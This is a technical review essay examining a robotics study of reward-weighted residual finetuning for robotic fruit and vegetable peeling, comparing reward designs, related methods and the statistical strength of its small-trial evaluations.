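Having the same expert label both thickness and overall appearance weakens the claim to combine metrics with judgement, because the main benefit of combining them is that they fail in different ways. Unlike a gauge, a person might get tired or judge thickness leniently because the finished peel looks good. If the expert tends to read thickness too low in dim images, the segment labels and the overall score will both be too generous, and the formula can't use one to correct the other.

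The thickness labels are still more than a second opinion on appearance, because they describe a physical property that anyone with a caliper could check. The design combines frequent, narrow judgements of thickness with rare, broad judgements of overall appearance, and that alone could make the reward more useful than a single grade.

### What an instrument would add

The Berkeley robot already has a force sensor at its wrist, so it could take some measurements throughout each stroke with almost no extra effort and no annotator. In *FORCA*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a robot peel a strip from a cucumber that a person held. They recorded the share of peeling time during which the blade lost contact (a force below 0.8 newtons for at least 0.2 seconds) and the share during which it pressed too hard (above 10 newtons). Over ten trials, a control program written with access to force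 readings lost contact 2.2% of the time, compared with 40.6% for one written without that access.

They don't measure how thick the strip is or whether it came off in one piece. Tan and colleagues also report a peeling ratio, the length of skin removed divided by the length intended, which was 81% with force readings and 37% without. The ratio adds up separate pieces, so a strip in three parts scores the same as an unbroken one of equal total length. *ForceMimic* (2024) used a stricter test on zucchini, requiring a continuous peel longer than 10 centimetres. One of its policies removed some skin without damaging the zucchini in 60% of attempts but passed the stricter test in only 10%.

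Instruments can also measure how well the finished vegetable was peeled. *A Preliminary Study of Hyperspectral Imaging Combined with Dual-Threshold Segmentation Technique* used a camera that records many wavelengths to find what share of a potato's surface had lost its skin. Across 30 potatoes, the average was 74.34%, compared with 75.04% by manual measurement. The standard deviation of the errors was 2.58%, so the method was also close on most individual potatoes. A figure for the whole surface can't show when during peeling, or on which stroke, skin was left behind.

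Thickness is harder than it looks. Measuring a cut piece afterwards is simple enough: *Periodic robust robotic rock chop via virtual model control* (2025) did it at four places on each slice, which separates hitting the target thickness from cutting evenly. For a peel, however, the right depth depends on how thick the skin is at that spot. Sun (2026), in *Action Representation for Spatial Generalization in Robot World Models*, built a simulated peeling task that keeps the two apart. If $h$ is the thickness of the skin at a point and $q$ is the depth that the blade removes there, then

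$$U = \text{average of } \max(h-q,\,0), \qquad O = \text{average of } \max(q-h,\,0).$$

$U$ is the skin left behind and $O$ is the flesh lost, both in millimetres. Suppose the skin is 1.5 mm thick everywhere and the blade removes 1.2 mm along half the strip and 1.8 mm along the other half. The average depth matches the skin thickness of 1.5 mm, but $U$ and $O$ are each 0.15 mm.

Sun also repeated 90 simulated strokes with identical blade paths on skin scaled to 0.8 and 1.2 times the original thickness. On the thicker skin, the strokes left 0.271 mm more peel on the fruit and removed 0.336 mm less flesh. Measuring the strip with a caliper would not reveal this, because the cut was the same and only the depth of the skin had changed. An expert who can see leftover skin or exposed flesh in the camera image might notice, so the human labels could contain information that a thickness gauge would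 miss. A better instrument would measure leftover skin and lost flesh separately.

These measurements still need weights. To rank candidate strokes, Sun uses the cost

$$J = \frac{U}{1.5} + 2\,\frac{O}{1.5} + 0.35\,V,$$

where $V$ measures how uneven the cut is relative to the skin. The uneven strip above has $V = 0.2$ and costs 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.07 = 0.37. The factor of 2 makes a millimetre of lost flesh twice as bad as a millimetre of leftover skin, which is a preference and not a measurement. The simulation is also purely geometric. It has no tearing, so it can't show what a ragged edge should cost.

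*A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (Luo and Yuan, 2026) used a reward with no human labels on a real robot. At each step, the reward increases as the knife moves down and decreases with the energy it uses, both computed from measured force and displacement. Luo and Yuan chose the two weights in preliminary trials so that neither term would dominate. The robot's cutting settled within two or three slices, which would be hard to match if a person had to grade each one. But the reward has no term for the quality of the cut, so a ragged slice made quickly and with little effort scores as well as a clean one. A peeling reward with the same omission would leave out most of what the Berkeley team wanted to improve.

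### Why train a model on labels that already exist?

The formula gives a reward for each frame of a labelled stroke. Lin and colleagues then train a reward model to predict that number. It is a network with three layers, and its inputs are the base policy's internal description of what the robot senses, $\phi(o_t)$, and the recorded action, $a_t$. Training minimises the mean squared error

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big(\hat r(\phi(o_t), a_t) - r_t\big)^2.$$

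The reward model is trained with the squared-error method for ratings, except that it compares predictions with targets frame by frame, rather than the sum over a stroke with one rating. The "preference" in the paper's title refers to grades, and the model is not trained on comparisons between two peels. Lin and colleagues list rewards based on rankings as future work.

One reason to use a model is to save labelling work. If an apple stroke takes as long as a cucumber stroke, about 46 seconds, then 150 strokes need nearly 14,000 thickness labels, compared with 150 overall scores. Lin and colleagues found that frequent, fine-grained rewards gave the best peels, and they argue that a model learned from a small labelled set offsets the work of producing them. The model can save work only on strokes the expert hasn't labelled, so it saves none on the demonstrations, which all have both kinds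 of label according to the appendix.

A model has other uses even there. If the expert called one segment "nominal" and a nearly identical one "slightly above", the network will tend to predict something in between, which evens out some of the inconsistency. The network can also run on camera images while the robot is peeling a new potato, for which there are no labels. Lin and colleagues use this by passing the reward model's hidden layer (the numbers it computes just before its prediction) to the residual policy, the small network that corrects the base policy's actions.

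Training leaves the base policy's description of the scene unchanged, or "frozen". A standard 18-layer network reduces the images to 64 numbers, and a smaller network does the same for the robot's state. Retraining both networks to predict quality would take far more than a couple of hundred strokes. But the base policy learned its description to imitate the expert's next movement, so details that matter only for quality, such as a ragged edge on the strip behind the blade, may be missing. The images are also only 160 by 120 pixels when they enter the network. Lin and colleagues call perception a bottleneck and suggest that another camera, facing the produce from the front, could improve estimates of peel thickness and surface quality.

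The overall score is also hard to predict because it describes a whole stroke, while the model receives one frame at a time. For example, two apple strokes might begin almost identically, both at nominal thickness, but one ends as a 9 and the other as a 4, so their early frames have targets of 1.0 and 0.91. If the inputs are the same, the model has to predict the same value for both, and 0.955 gives the lowest average squared error. Sun states the general limit that when two equally common cases look identical to a predictor but have outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, its average squared error can't fall below $(y_1-y_2)^2/4$, which is about 0.002 here. More training won't reduce this minimum, but an input that showed how the stroke was likely to end would.

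With enough strokes, this averaging could help. If a slight tilt of the blade usually leads to a short peel, frames with that tilt will have lower targets on average, and the model can learn to score them lower before anything has gone wrong. The overall score would then give the robot some feedback on individual moments. On apple, though, the model would have to find that pattern in differences of at most 0.15, from 150 strokes.

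## How does the learned reward change what the robot does?

A reward model only scores behaviour, so to get better peels, Lin and colleagues trained a small second network to shift the robot's knife movements towards the better-scoring moments in recorded strokes. They reused the strokes that had trained the base policy, without having the robot practise.

### Correcting a frozen policy

The base policy stays frozen throughout. The second network, the *residual policy*, outputs a correction $a_t^{\text{res}}$, which the robot adds to the base policy's action:

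$$a_t^{\text{final}} = a_t^{\text{base}} + a_t^{\text{res}}.$$

If the base policy would lower the blade by 1.0 mm and the residual policy adds a correction of 0.3 mm upwards, the blade goes down 0.7 mm. The residual policy has two layers and takes three inputs: the base policy's internal description of the scene, the base action, and $h_t$, the reward model's hidden layer.

For every recorded step, the recording contains the person's action $a_t$, and the frozen policy can supply its own action for the same scene. The difference between them is the correction that would have reproduced the person's movement. Training minimises

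$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[w_t\,\big\lVert a_t^{\text{res}} - (a_t - a_t^{\text{base}})\big\rVert^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\lVert a_t^{\text{res}}\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all recorded steps. The first term is *reward-weighted behavioural cloning*, which is ordinary imitation except that steps with a higher reward count for more. The second term penalises large corrections, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The weight of a step with reward $r_t$ is

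$$w_t = \frac{e^{\beta r_t}}{\mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{\beta r_t}\big]}.$$

Dividing by the average keeps the mean weight at 1. A larger $\beta$ makes training favour steps with higher rewards more strongly, and at $\beta = 0$ every step counts equally. Lin and colleagues don't give its value, but with $\beta = 5$, for example, three steps with rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 would have weights of about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60.

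Suppose those three steps come from nearly the same spot on three apples. In the worst step, the person cut 0.4 mm deeper than the base policy would, in the middle step exactly as deep, and in the best step 0.4 mm shallower. Plain imitation averages these to no correction. With the weights, the best correction is 0.34 mm shallower, or 0.31 mm if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

Sharper weighting reduces the effective amount of data. Those three steps carry about as much information as 1.3 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. There are only 150 apple strokes, so a large $\beta$ could leave the network fitting just a handful of them.

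The weights are never negative, so a gouged frame with a reward of 0 still pulls the policy slightly towards gouging, though at $\beta = 5$ it has only 1/148 of the weight of a flawless frame. The robot learns to avoid the gouge only if someone did better at a similar spot. Otherwise, the penalty on corrections keeps the robot close to its base action. For example, if every recorded step in some situation has a weight of 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best correction covers only a third of the gap between the base action and the recorded ones. This probably keeps the robot's approach to the fruit mostly unchanged, since the approach seems to earn no reward.

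The penalty also helps preserve the diffusion policy's ability to pick one of several good movements. Without it, and with enough data, the best final action would be the weighted average of the recorded actions, whatever the base policy had proposed. Averaging may do little harm here because peeling strokes all run in the same direction, but it could be harmful in a task with two distinct ways to succeed.

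### How the two judgements enter the weight

Because the reward is a weighted sum and the weight is an exponential, the two human judgements separate into factors:

$$e^{\beta r} = e^{\beta\alpha R_{\text{quant}}}\times e^{\beta(1-\alpha)R_{\text{qual}}}.$$

The overall score scales a whole stroke up or down, while thickness picks out moments within it.

On an apple, again with $\beta = 5$, thickness affects how much a frame counts far more than the overall score does. A frame of nominal thickness counts about 20 times as much as a "below nominal" frame from the same stroke. Raising the overall score from 4 to 9 makes each frame count 1.6 times as much, and raising it over the full range, from "discard" to flawless, makes each frame count 2.1 times as much. On a potato, where the overall score has a larger share of the reward, the full range makes each frame count 3.5 times as much.

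The separation fails below the reward's threshold because the reward no longer includes the overall score there. A gouge therefore counts the same in an otherwise good peel as in a ruined one.

### Two gaps in the description

It isn't clear whether the weight uses the expert's labels or the reward model's predictions. In the formulas, the weight uses $r_t$, the reward computed from human annotations. But Lin and colleagues write that the weight emphasises samples with higher "predicted preference", and they introduce their comparison of finetuning methods by asking how to use a reward model that can score each step. Either is possible because the demonstrations already have labels.

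Whether the weights come from the reward model's predictions or from the labels affects how much the model influences the robot. If they come from predictions, the policy benefits from the network's smoothing of inconsistent labels. If they come from labels, the model influences the robot only through its hidden layer $h_t$, because its predictions don't affect the weights.

The second gap is that Lin and colleagues define the reward model's action input only as the recorded action. When the robot peels a new apple, there is no recording, so the base action presumably takes its place. If training used the recorded action to compute $h_t$, then $h_t$ would contain information about the action that the residual policy has to reproduce. The network could learn to rely on this information, which would be missing when the robot peels a new apple. Using the base action during both training and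 deployment would avoid this.

### Other ways of using the same reward

Lin and colleagues tested five alternatives on apple and potato.

Two of them change how steps are weighted. The *trajectory-centred advantage* subtracts a baseline for the stroke from each step's reward, $A_t = r_t - b_\tau$, so a step counts for more if it was better than the rest of its stroke. *Hard filtering* keeps a fixed top fraction of steps and weights them equally.

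*Implicit Q-learning*, a reinforcement learning method, trains extra networks on the recordings to estimate $Q$, the future reward after a given action in a given situation, and $V$, the future reward expected from that situation. Imitation then weights each action by an exponential function of its *advantage*, $A = Q - V$. In principle, this handles delayed consequences. For example, a slight tilt of the blade may leave the thickness nominal now but cause a gouge two seconds later. $Q$ can include that gouge, while the reward for the current step can't.

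The last two change what gets trained. One drops the residual policy and finetunes the base policy directly, and the other trains a new policy from scratch with reward weights.

| Method | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted residual | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Base policy, no finetuning | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Trajectory-centred advantage | 0% | 1.2 | 60% | 4.6 |
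| Hard filtering | 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning weights | 0% | 0.2 | 0% | 2.6 |
| Finetuning without a residual | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |
| Training from scratch | 0% | 0.4 | 0% | 0.0 |

Success again means an overall score above 3. A gap between 0% and 100% would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with five trials per policy. Every alternative scored lower than the policy it was supposed to improve. On apples, the original policy succeeded 60% of the time, and each alternative left the robot unable to peel.

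Lin and colleagues attribute the results mainly to stability. They report that their supervised method trained more stably and needed less infrastructure than the one guided by implicit Q-learning. They conclude that a stable policy needs both the two-stage training and the residual network. They had expected the trajectory-centred advantage to give more localised credit, but it did worse than the raw reward.

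This may be because of how the advantage is calculated. If the baseline is the stroke's average reward, subtracting it removes whatever is common to every step, including nearly all of the overall score. A flawless stroke with a reward of 1.0 at every step and a poor one with 0.4 at every step would both have an advantage of 0 throughout, so training would imitate them equally.

Missing approach frames could explain some of the other failures. If the approach earns no reward, hard filtering discards those frames, and a policy trained from scratch with sharp weights learns almost nothing from them. Such a policy might never bring the blade to the potato properly, which would fit an average score of 0.0. The residual policy avoids this problem because the frozen base policy still handles the approach.

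The result for implicit Q-learning is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the description, that variant finetuned the base policy itself. It therefore differs from the winning method both in its weights and in having no residual. A fairer comparison is with direct finetuning by reward weights, which also failed on apples and scored 3.0 on potatoes, against 2.6 for implicit Q-learning. Both variants may have done poorly mostly because they changed the base policy using so few strokes, whatever the weights. An implicit Q-learning advantage applied to a residual policy might have done much better.

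Adding a residual policy trained with equal weights to the table would help separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of adding a second network and training for longer. The baseline for apples may also have been trained on less data than the finetuned policy. Its 60% and 3.8 are identical to the figures that Lin and colleagues give for a policy trained on 100 strokes, whereas the final apple set has 150. They say that all the compared policies used the same dataset, but if the base policy did have fewer strokes, part of its gap to the finetuned policy comes from the difference in data.

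### Does reward weighting work on other robots?

Weighted imitation is older than this study. *ARM* (2026) traces it to methods such as advantage-weighted regression and implicit Q-learning, which rely on a reward from the environment. More recent methods get the reward from a learned model.

The clearest independent test comes from folding T-shirts. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, finetuned a large pretrained policy on 200 hours of demonstrations of very mixed quality. Their reward model estimates how far the folding has progressed, and the weight of an action depends on how much progress follows it. Actions that lose progress get a weight of zero, so this rule can discard bad actions completely, which an exponential can't. Each figure below is out of 12 trials:

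| Training | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All demonstrations, weights from a weaker reward model | 6 | 3 |
| All demonstrations, weights from the SARM reward model | 10 | 8 |

Direct finetuning probably doesn't always collapse as it did in the peeling study, since the shirt policy made these large gains without a residual network. The difference may be that the shirt policy used a large pretrained model and 200 hours of data, while the peeling study used a small model and a couple of hours of strokes. Crude filtering also helped on the flat shirt, but it failed completely on the crumpled one, where Chen, Yu and colleagues argue that duration alone can't identify the demonstrations that require good judgement.

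With the weaker reward model, much of the benefit disappeared. Cao and colleagues saw something similar in their assembly tasks, in an earlier round than the one with 75% and 67% success. Weights from their own model gave 58% success on both tasks, compared with 42% for equal weights, while weights from a rival model gave 33% and 42%. With 12 trials per figure, these are differences of only one to three successes, but they also suggest that imitation with bad weights may be no better than imitation with equal weights. Reward weights can also help with smaller datasets. In *TOPReward* (2026), a policy finetuned on 50 demonstrations per task completed more subtasks with reward weights than without them on all six real tasks.

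### Reinforcement learning against a learned reward

With reward-weighted cloning, the robot can only choose among recorded actions. If every demonstrator peeled a little too thickly, no weighting will produce a strip thinner than the thinnest in the data, unless the network happens to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning lets the robot try its own actions and keep those that score well under the learned reward.

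Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, did this with a diffusion policy, the same type of base policy as in the peeling study. They wanted to give a trained robot a new preference without new demonstrations. They first ran the trained policy in simulation and drew random pairs of single moments from its rollouts. A person said which moment in each pair was better, or that they were equal. The team then fitted a reward to 1,024 such pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Comparing single moments instead of clips removes the credit assignment problem at this stage, but the labels can't capture anything that only shows over time, such as a jerky movement.

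The experiments covered three preferences. In a pushing task, where a round tool slides a T-shaped block onto a target, the tool should stay out of one corner of the workspace. In a stacking task, a robot arm should either center one block on another or, for the third preference, turn it to line up with the block below. A person labeled the pushing data by comparing tool positions, while the stacking labels came from the horizontal offset or the angle between the blocks, which a simulator measures exactly. The two stacking preferences therefore test whether a policy can follow a learned reward, but provide little evidence about learning a quality that only a person can judge.

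The next step is harder for a diffusion policy than for most others. Standard reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward, so it needs to know how probable each action was. A diffusion policy reaches its action through many rounds of removing noise, and no simple formula gives the probability of the result. But each single round draws from a normal distribution, whose probability is easy to compute. Chen, Jha and colleagues therefore treated the 50 rounds as 50 small decisions, with the reward arriving after the last one. The policy gradient is then

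$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(S_t, A_t)\sum_{k}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(A_t^{k-1}\mid A_t^{k}, S_t\big)\Big],$$

where $S_t$ is what the robot has just sensed, $A_t^k$ is the partly denoised sequence of actions at round $k$, and $r$ adds up the scores of the moments that the finished sequence leads to. If the sequence scores well, training makes all the rounds that produced it more likely. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy.

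This reward covers only the new preference, so a tool that stays out of the forbidden corner would score perfectly even if it never touched the block. To prevent that, the method subtracts a penalty equal to $\alpha$ times the *KL divergence* between the finetuned policy and the original, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward moving away from the original policy, but the results fit a minus sign.) This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the share of thickness in the peeling reward.

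| Preference | Measure | Before | After | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the corner | Attempts that stayed out | 0% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Centre the block | Final offset | 3.91 cm | 0.94 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Align the block | Final angle | 33.0° | 21.2° | 88% | 96% |

The text describes the first measure as the share of attempts that *entered* the corner, but the figures must count attempts that stayed out, because otherwise finetuning would have taught the robot the opposite of the preference. The detour lengthened the average attempt from 58 steps to 120 and slightly lowered the success rate. In stacking, following the preference also helps with the task, since a centred block is less likely to fall, and success rose. The result is only partial, though, because the block was still 21 degrees out of line.

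Chen, Jha and colleagues also varied the penalty in the pushing task from 0.5 down to 0. The policy hardly changed when the penalty was high, and when it was low the policy followed the new reward closely but got much worse at pushing the block. The right setting lay in between, and they had to find it by hand. The penalty's effect was less regular in the stacking task.

The two routes are closer relatives than they look. Consider a single decision, and suppose we want the highest average reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the recorded behaviour. The best policy then has a known form,

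$$\pi^*(a) \propto \mu(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)},$$

where $\mu(a)$ is how often action $a$ appears in the recordings. For three equally common actions with rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and a $\beta$ of 5, this gives probabilities of 2%, 12% and 87%, which are the earlier weights divided by three. Exponential weighting therefore aims at the same kind of compromise as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and a large $\beta$ corresponds to a weak penalty. The weights reach it by recounting old actions, while reinforcement learning has to generate and score new ones.

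### Robot time and data

Finetuning the peeling robot needed no robot time beyond the tests, but it did need both kinds of label for every stroke. FDPP needed 1,024 quick comparisons and a simulator in which the policy could practise freely, and it leaves real robots to future work. Its method would not be easy to use for peeling, because no simulator models the tearing of potato skin realistically enough.

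PPO would need many attempts on real hardware because it learns only from attempts by the current version of the policy and then discards them. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, judge that an earlier residual method of this kind needs too many attempts for a real robot. They kept the frozen base policy and the added correction, but trained the correction on all past attempts plus the original demonstrations. The correction learned on a real humanoid with two five-fingered hands, from a reward that indicates only whether the attempt succeeded. The design used in the peeling study can therefore be trained on a real robot, provided that the training method reuses its data.

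Some real-robot training with a learned reward is now quick. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raised a policy's success rate from almost zero to 95% in about 150 rollouts, roughly an hour on the robot. It adapted its reward model to the new task with a single demonstration, but the model had already been trained on more than 3,400 hours of video. The paper's successor, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), used 200 attempts with a learned reward on the task of fitting a block onto four pegs. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 rollouts per task in each round of training and avoided reinforcement learning by tagging recorded actions as better or worse than usual.

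Good demonstrations can reduce the amount of practice a robot needs. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) studies robots that first imitate demonstrations and then learn online from preferences. It proves that the bound on the reward lost while learning shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. In simulation, the combined method lost less reward than imitation or preference learning alone.

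At the pace of the cucumber demonstrations, 150 practice strokes would take a peeling robot nearly two hours and use about 25 potatoes, and someone would have to be there to swap them. That is manageable for one experiment, but less so for the dozens of training runs that a comparison like the one above would require. Lin and colleagues call online reinforcement learning a promising next step and food waste a practical limitation of research like theirs.

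Practice would also require the reward model to score cuts unlike any in its training set, because a robot that explores will produce them. In reward-weighted cloning, the model has to score only the labelled demonstrations. Tan, Chen and colleagues warn that scores for unfamiliar behaviour can be falsely high, so their method gives less weight to a progress estimate when predictions made from the start of the task and from its goal disagree. In FDPP's pushing task, the learned reward stayed close to zero at positions the original policy had never visited, so it gave the robot no guidance from human judgements there.

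## Did the combined reward produce better peels than either part alone?

Lin and colleagues compared the base policy with three finetuned versions on apples and potatoes. The finetuned versions used residual policies trained on the combined reward, on thickness alone, or on the overall score alone. Each policy had five trials per kind of produce, and a trial again counted as a success if its overall score was above 3.

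| Policy | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 100% (57–100) | 7.1 | 100% (57–100) | 7.3 |
| Base policy, no finetuning | 60% (23–88) | 3.8 | 80% (38–96) | 5.9 |
| Thickness only | 40% (12–77) | 3.8 | 60% (23–88) | 4.0 |
| Overall score only | 0% (0–43) | 1.4 | 60% (23–88) | 4.4 |

Each range is a 95% Wilson interval, which is roughly the set of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. When all $n$ trials succeed, the lower end is $n/(n+3.84)$, which is 57% for five trials and 72% for ten. So a robot that succeeds in all five trials might still fail 40% of the time over the long run.

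The combined reward gave the best results on both apples and potatoes. The abstract's "up to 40%" improvement is the apple result, a rise of 40 percentage points over the base policy. On potatoes the rise was 20 points, or one extra success in five trials.

### How much can five trials show?

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would split the failures between two policies at least as unevenly as observed. On apples, the base policy failed in two of its five trials, and the policy finetuned with the combined reward failed in none of its five. If the two policies were equally good, any two of the ten trials would be equally likely to be the failures, which makes 45 possible pairs. Both failures belong to the base policy in 10 of those pairs and to the finetuned policy in another 10, so the p-value is 20/45, or 0.44.

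| Combined reward compared with | Apple | Potato | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Thickness only | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Overall score only | 0.008 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Within a single kind of produce, only the comparison with the overall score on apples meets that threshold. Pooling apples and potatoes gives a p-value of 0.03 for the comparison with thickness. But that is one of three comparisons, and a standard correction (Bonferroni's) divides the threshold by three, to 0.017, which the result does not meet.

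The trials show that the combined reward beat the overall score alone, and they suggest that it also beat thickness alone. They don't establish the study's main claim that finetuning on the combined reward improved on the base policy.

In their revised paper, Lin and colleagues sensibly advise caution where intervals overlap. But overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, as *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, points out. For example, the intervals for five successes out of five (57–100%) and one out of five (4–62%) overlap, yet Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.048.

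The average scores hint that some policies may have had more than five trials. The overall score is a whole number, so the average of five scores has to be a multiple of 0.2. The averages for the thickness-only and overall-score-only policies fit this, but 7.1, 7.3 and the base policy's 5.9 don't. Another possible explanation is that the expert gave some half points. Lin and colleagues also report ten-trial tests that match the table, with 100% success on familiar apples and potatoes and the same success rates and averages for the base policies. If the table reuses those results, the p-value against the base policy is 0.09 on apples, 0.47 on potatoes and 0.02 for both together. That would be fair evidence that the policies differ. It wouldn't show that the reward made the difference, because the ten-trial apple policy had learned from fewer strokes than the final set contains.

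Small tests are normal in this field. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, found 39 papers that give a number of real trials per condition. The most common number was 10 and the median was 15. The survey calculates that even 20 trials per method are too few to statistically distinguish two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers with 10 to 20 trials per condition typically give no confidence intervals, so the revised peeling paper reports its uncertainty more openly than most. Smaller differences need far more trials. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

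A count of successes also throws away most of what the expert recorded, because a 4 and a 9 both count as one success. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, show how graded scores can be used instead. Their method tests two policies in pairs of trials, with scores $r_1$ and $r_0$ between 0 and 1, and updates a running measure of evidence that starts at 1:

$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)\,X_n.$$

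The setting $\xi$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each pair counts. If $X$ reaches 20, testing stops and the researchers conclude that the new policy is better. If it isn't better, the chance of reaching that conclusion is at most 5%. Snyder and colleagues applied this test to Toyota's trials of a robot that cuts an apple into slices. When they recorded only success or failure, 50 trials per policy weren't enough to reach a conclusion, but 29 were enough when they used scores for partial progress.

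We can roughly estimate how many pairs peeling would need by dividing the average scores by 9 and setting $\xi$ to 1. On apples, the combined reward leads the base policy by 0.37, so each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.37, and the evidence passes 20 after 10 pairs. On potatoes, the lead is 0.16, and passing 20 takes 21 pairs. Real peels vary around the average, so both would need somewhat more pairs.

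The individual scores might be enough to show that the combined reward beat the base policy on apples. The published averages are consistent with every peel under the combined reward outscoring every peel by the base policy. If that happened, a rank-based test with five trials each would give a p-value of 0.008. It can't have happened on potatoes. The base policy's failed peel scored at most 3, so its other four averaged at least 6.6 and at least one of them must have scored 7 or more. The combined reward averaged 7.3, so at least one of its peels scored 7 or less.

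### Why would half a reward be worse than none?

Finetuning on only one component of the reward lowered the success rate below the base policy's in all four cases. One would expect each component to help, or at worst to change nothing, because the base policy stays frozen and the training penalises large corrections.

The drop in success after training on only one part of the reward may be due to chance. Across both kinds of produce, the base policy succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, the thickness-only policy in 5 and the overall-only policy in 3. Fisher's test against the base policy gives p = 0.65 for the thickness-only policy and p = 0.18 for the overall-only policy. But apple scores fell from 3.8 with the base policy to 1.4 with the overall-only policy, which is hard to attribute to chance.

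Thickness doesn't reflect length, and the overall score doesn't show which moments in a stroke were good. These gaps could explain why neither component helped on its own, but they don't explain harm as well. The overall-only policy did worst on apples even though success was also measured by the overall score. The thickness-only policy may have cut strips that were better in thickness, but we can't tell because Lin and colleagues compare the finished policies only by success and overall score.

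The weights make the apple result harder to explain. Even under the combined reward, how much an apple frame counts depends mostly on thickness, so a policy trained on thickness alone should behave much like the combined-reward policy. But it averaged 3.8, while the combined-reward policy averaged 7.1.

The overall score may also have helped through the reward model's hidden layer, which is passed to the residual policy. To predict the combined reward, the model has to learn signs of how a stroke will end. Training on thickness alone doesn't require this. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simpler one is that results vary noticeably when the same policy is trained twice, and that the combined reward did better by chance.

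In another experiment, Lin and colleagues varied how often the reward changed during a stroke and how finely it distinguished good from bad. A *binary* reward has only two values. Sixty steps last six seconds.

| Reward | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, fine-grained (combined reward) | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Every step, binary | 0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
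| Every 60 steps, fine-grained | 0% | 1.0 | 20% | 3.8 |
| Once per trajectory, fine-grained | 40% | 2.3 | 0% | 1.2 |

The difference is much clearer than in the comparison of components. With the apple and potato results pooled, the best reward outperforms each of the others (p < 0.001).

More frequent rewards didn't consistently produce better peels. On apples, one reward for the whole stroke did better than one every six seconds, but on potatoes it did worse. The binary reward was given as often as the best-performing reward, yet every peel it produced scored 0, the grade for "discard". If Lin and colleagues chose settings such as $\beta$ and the length of training to suit the combined reward and then reused them for the others, the comparison also favored the combined reward.

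The last row deserves a closer look. A fine-grained reward given once per trajectory is very similar to the overall score alone, since both give every step of a stroke the same number. (They may not be identical, because the trajectory reward could also include the average thickness.) Yet the results nearly reverse:

| Reward | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
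| Overall score only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Once per trajectory, fine-grained | 40% | 2.3 | 0% | 1.2 |

On potatoes, two nearly identical methods differ by 3.2 points. The combined reward's lead over the base policy is 3.3 points on apples and only 1.4 on potatoes.

Similarly, hard filtering resembles a binary reward at every step, but it succeeded on four out of five potatoes, while the binary reward succeeded on none. These pairs are the closest the study comes to repeating an experiment, and they suggest that results can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the reward's design.

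The p-values don't account for this, because they cover only chance variation across the trials of a single trained policy. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* states that its intervals have the same limit. This limit matters more than usual in the peeling study because every comparison uses the same combined-reward results as its reference. If the combined-reward policy happened to train well, all the alternatives look worse. Training three or four policies on each reward with different random seeds would show how large the effect is, and would need no new labels.

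### Was it the reward, or the extra training?

Lin and colleagues do not report a residual policy trained with equal weights, the control that would show how much the reward contributed. If such a policy also peeled every apple, the reward would have added little. If it performed like the base policy, the reward would account for the improvement. It might also perform worse than the base policy. That would explain the poor results of the single components, because the residual network would do harm by itself and only a good enough reward would offset that harm.

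The single-component policies had the same second network and presumably as much training, but neither improved on the base policy, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the combined reward's success. The overall-only policy may even have been close to the missing control. If nearly all the demonstrations scored between 7 and 9, their rewards would lie between 0.8 and 1.0, and with an illustrative $\beta$ of 5 no stroke would count more than 2.7 times as much as another. The comparison with the single-component policies is the study's best argument that the reward itself mattered, but it rests on results that seem to vary a lot from one training run to the next.

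### Did the graders know which policy they were scoring?

Lin and colleagues don't mention hiding the policy's identity from the person who ran or scored the trials. According to the statement of contributions in the March 2026 version, Toru Lin collected all the demonstrations and ran all the evaluations, while Shuying Deng labelled the preference data and finetuned the policies. Whoever scored the test peels could easily have known which policy made each one.

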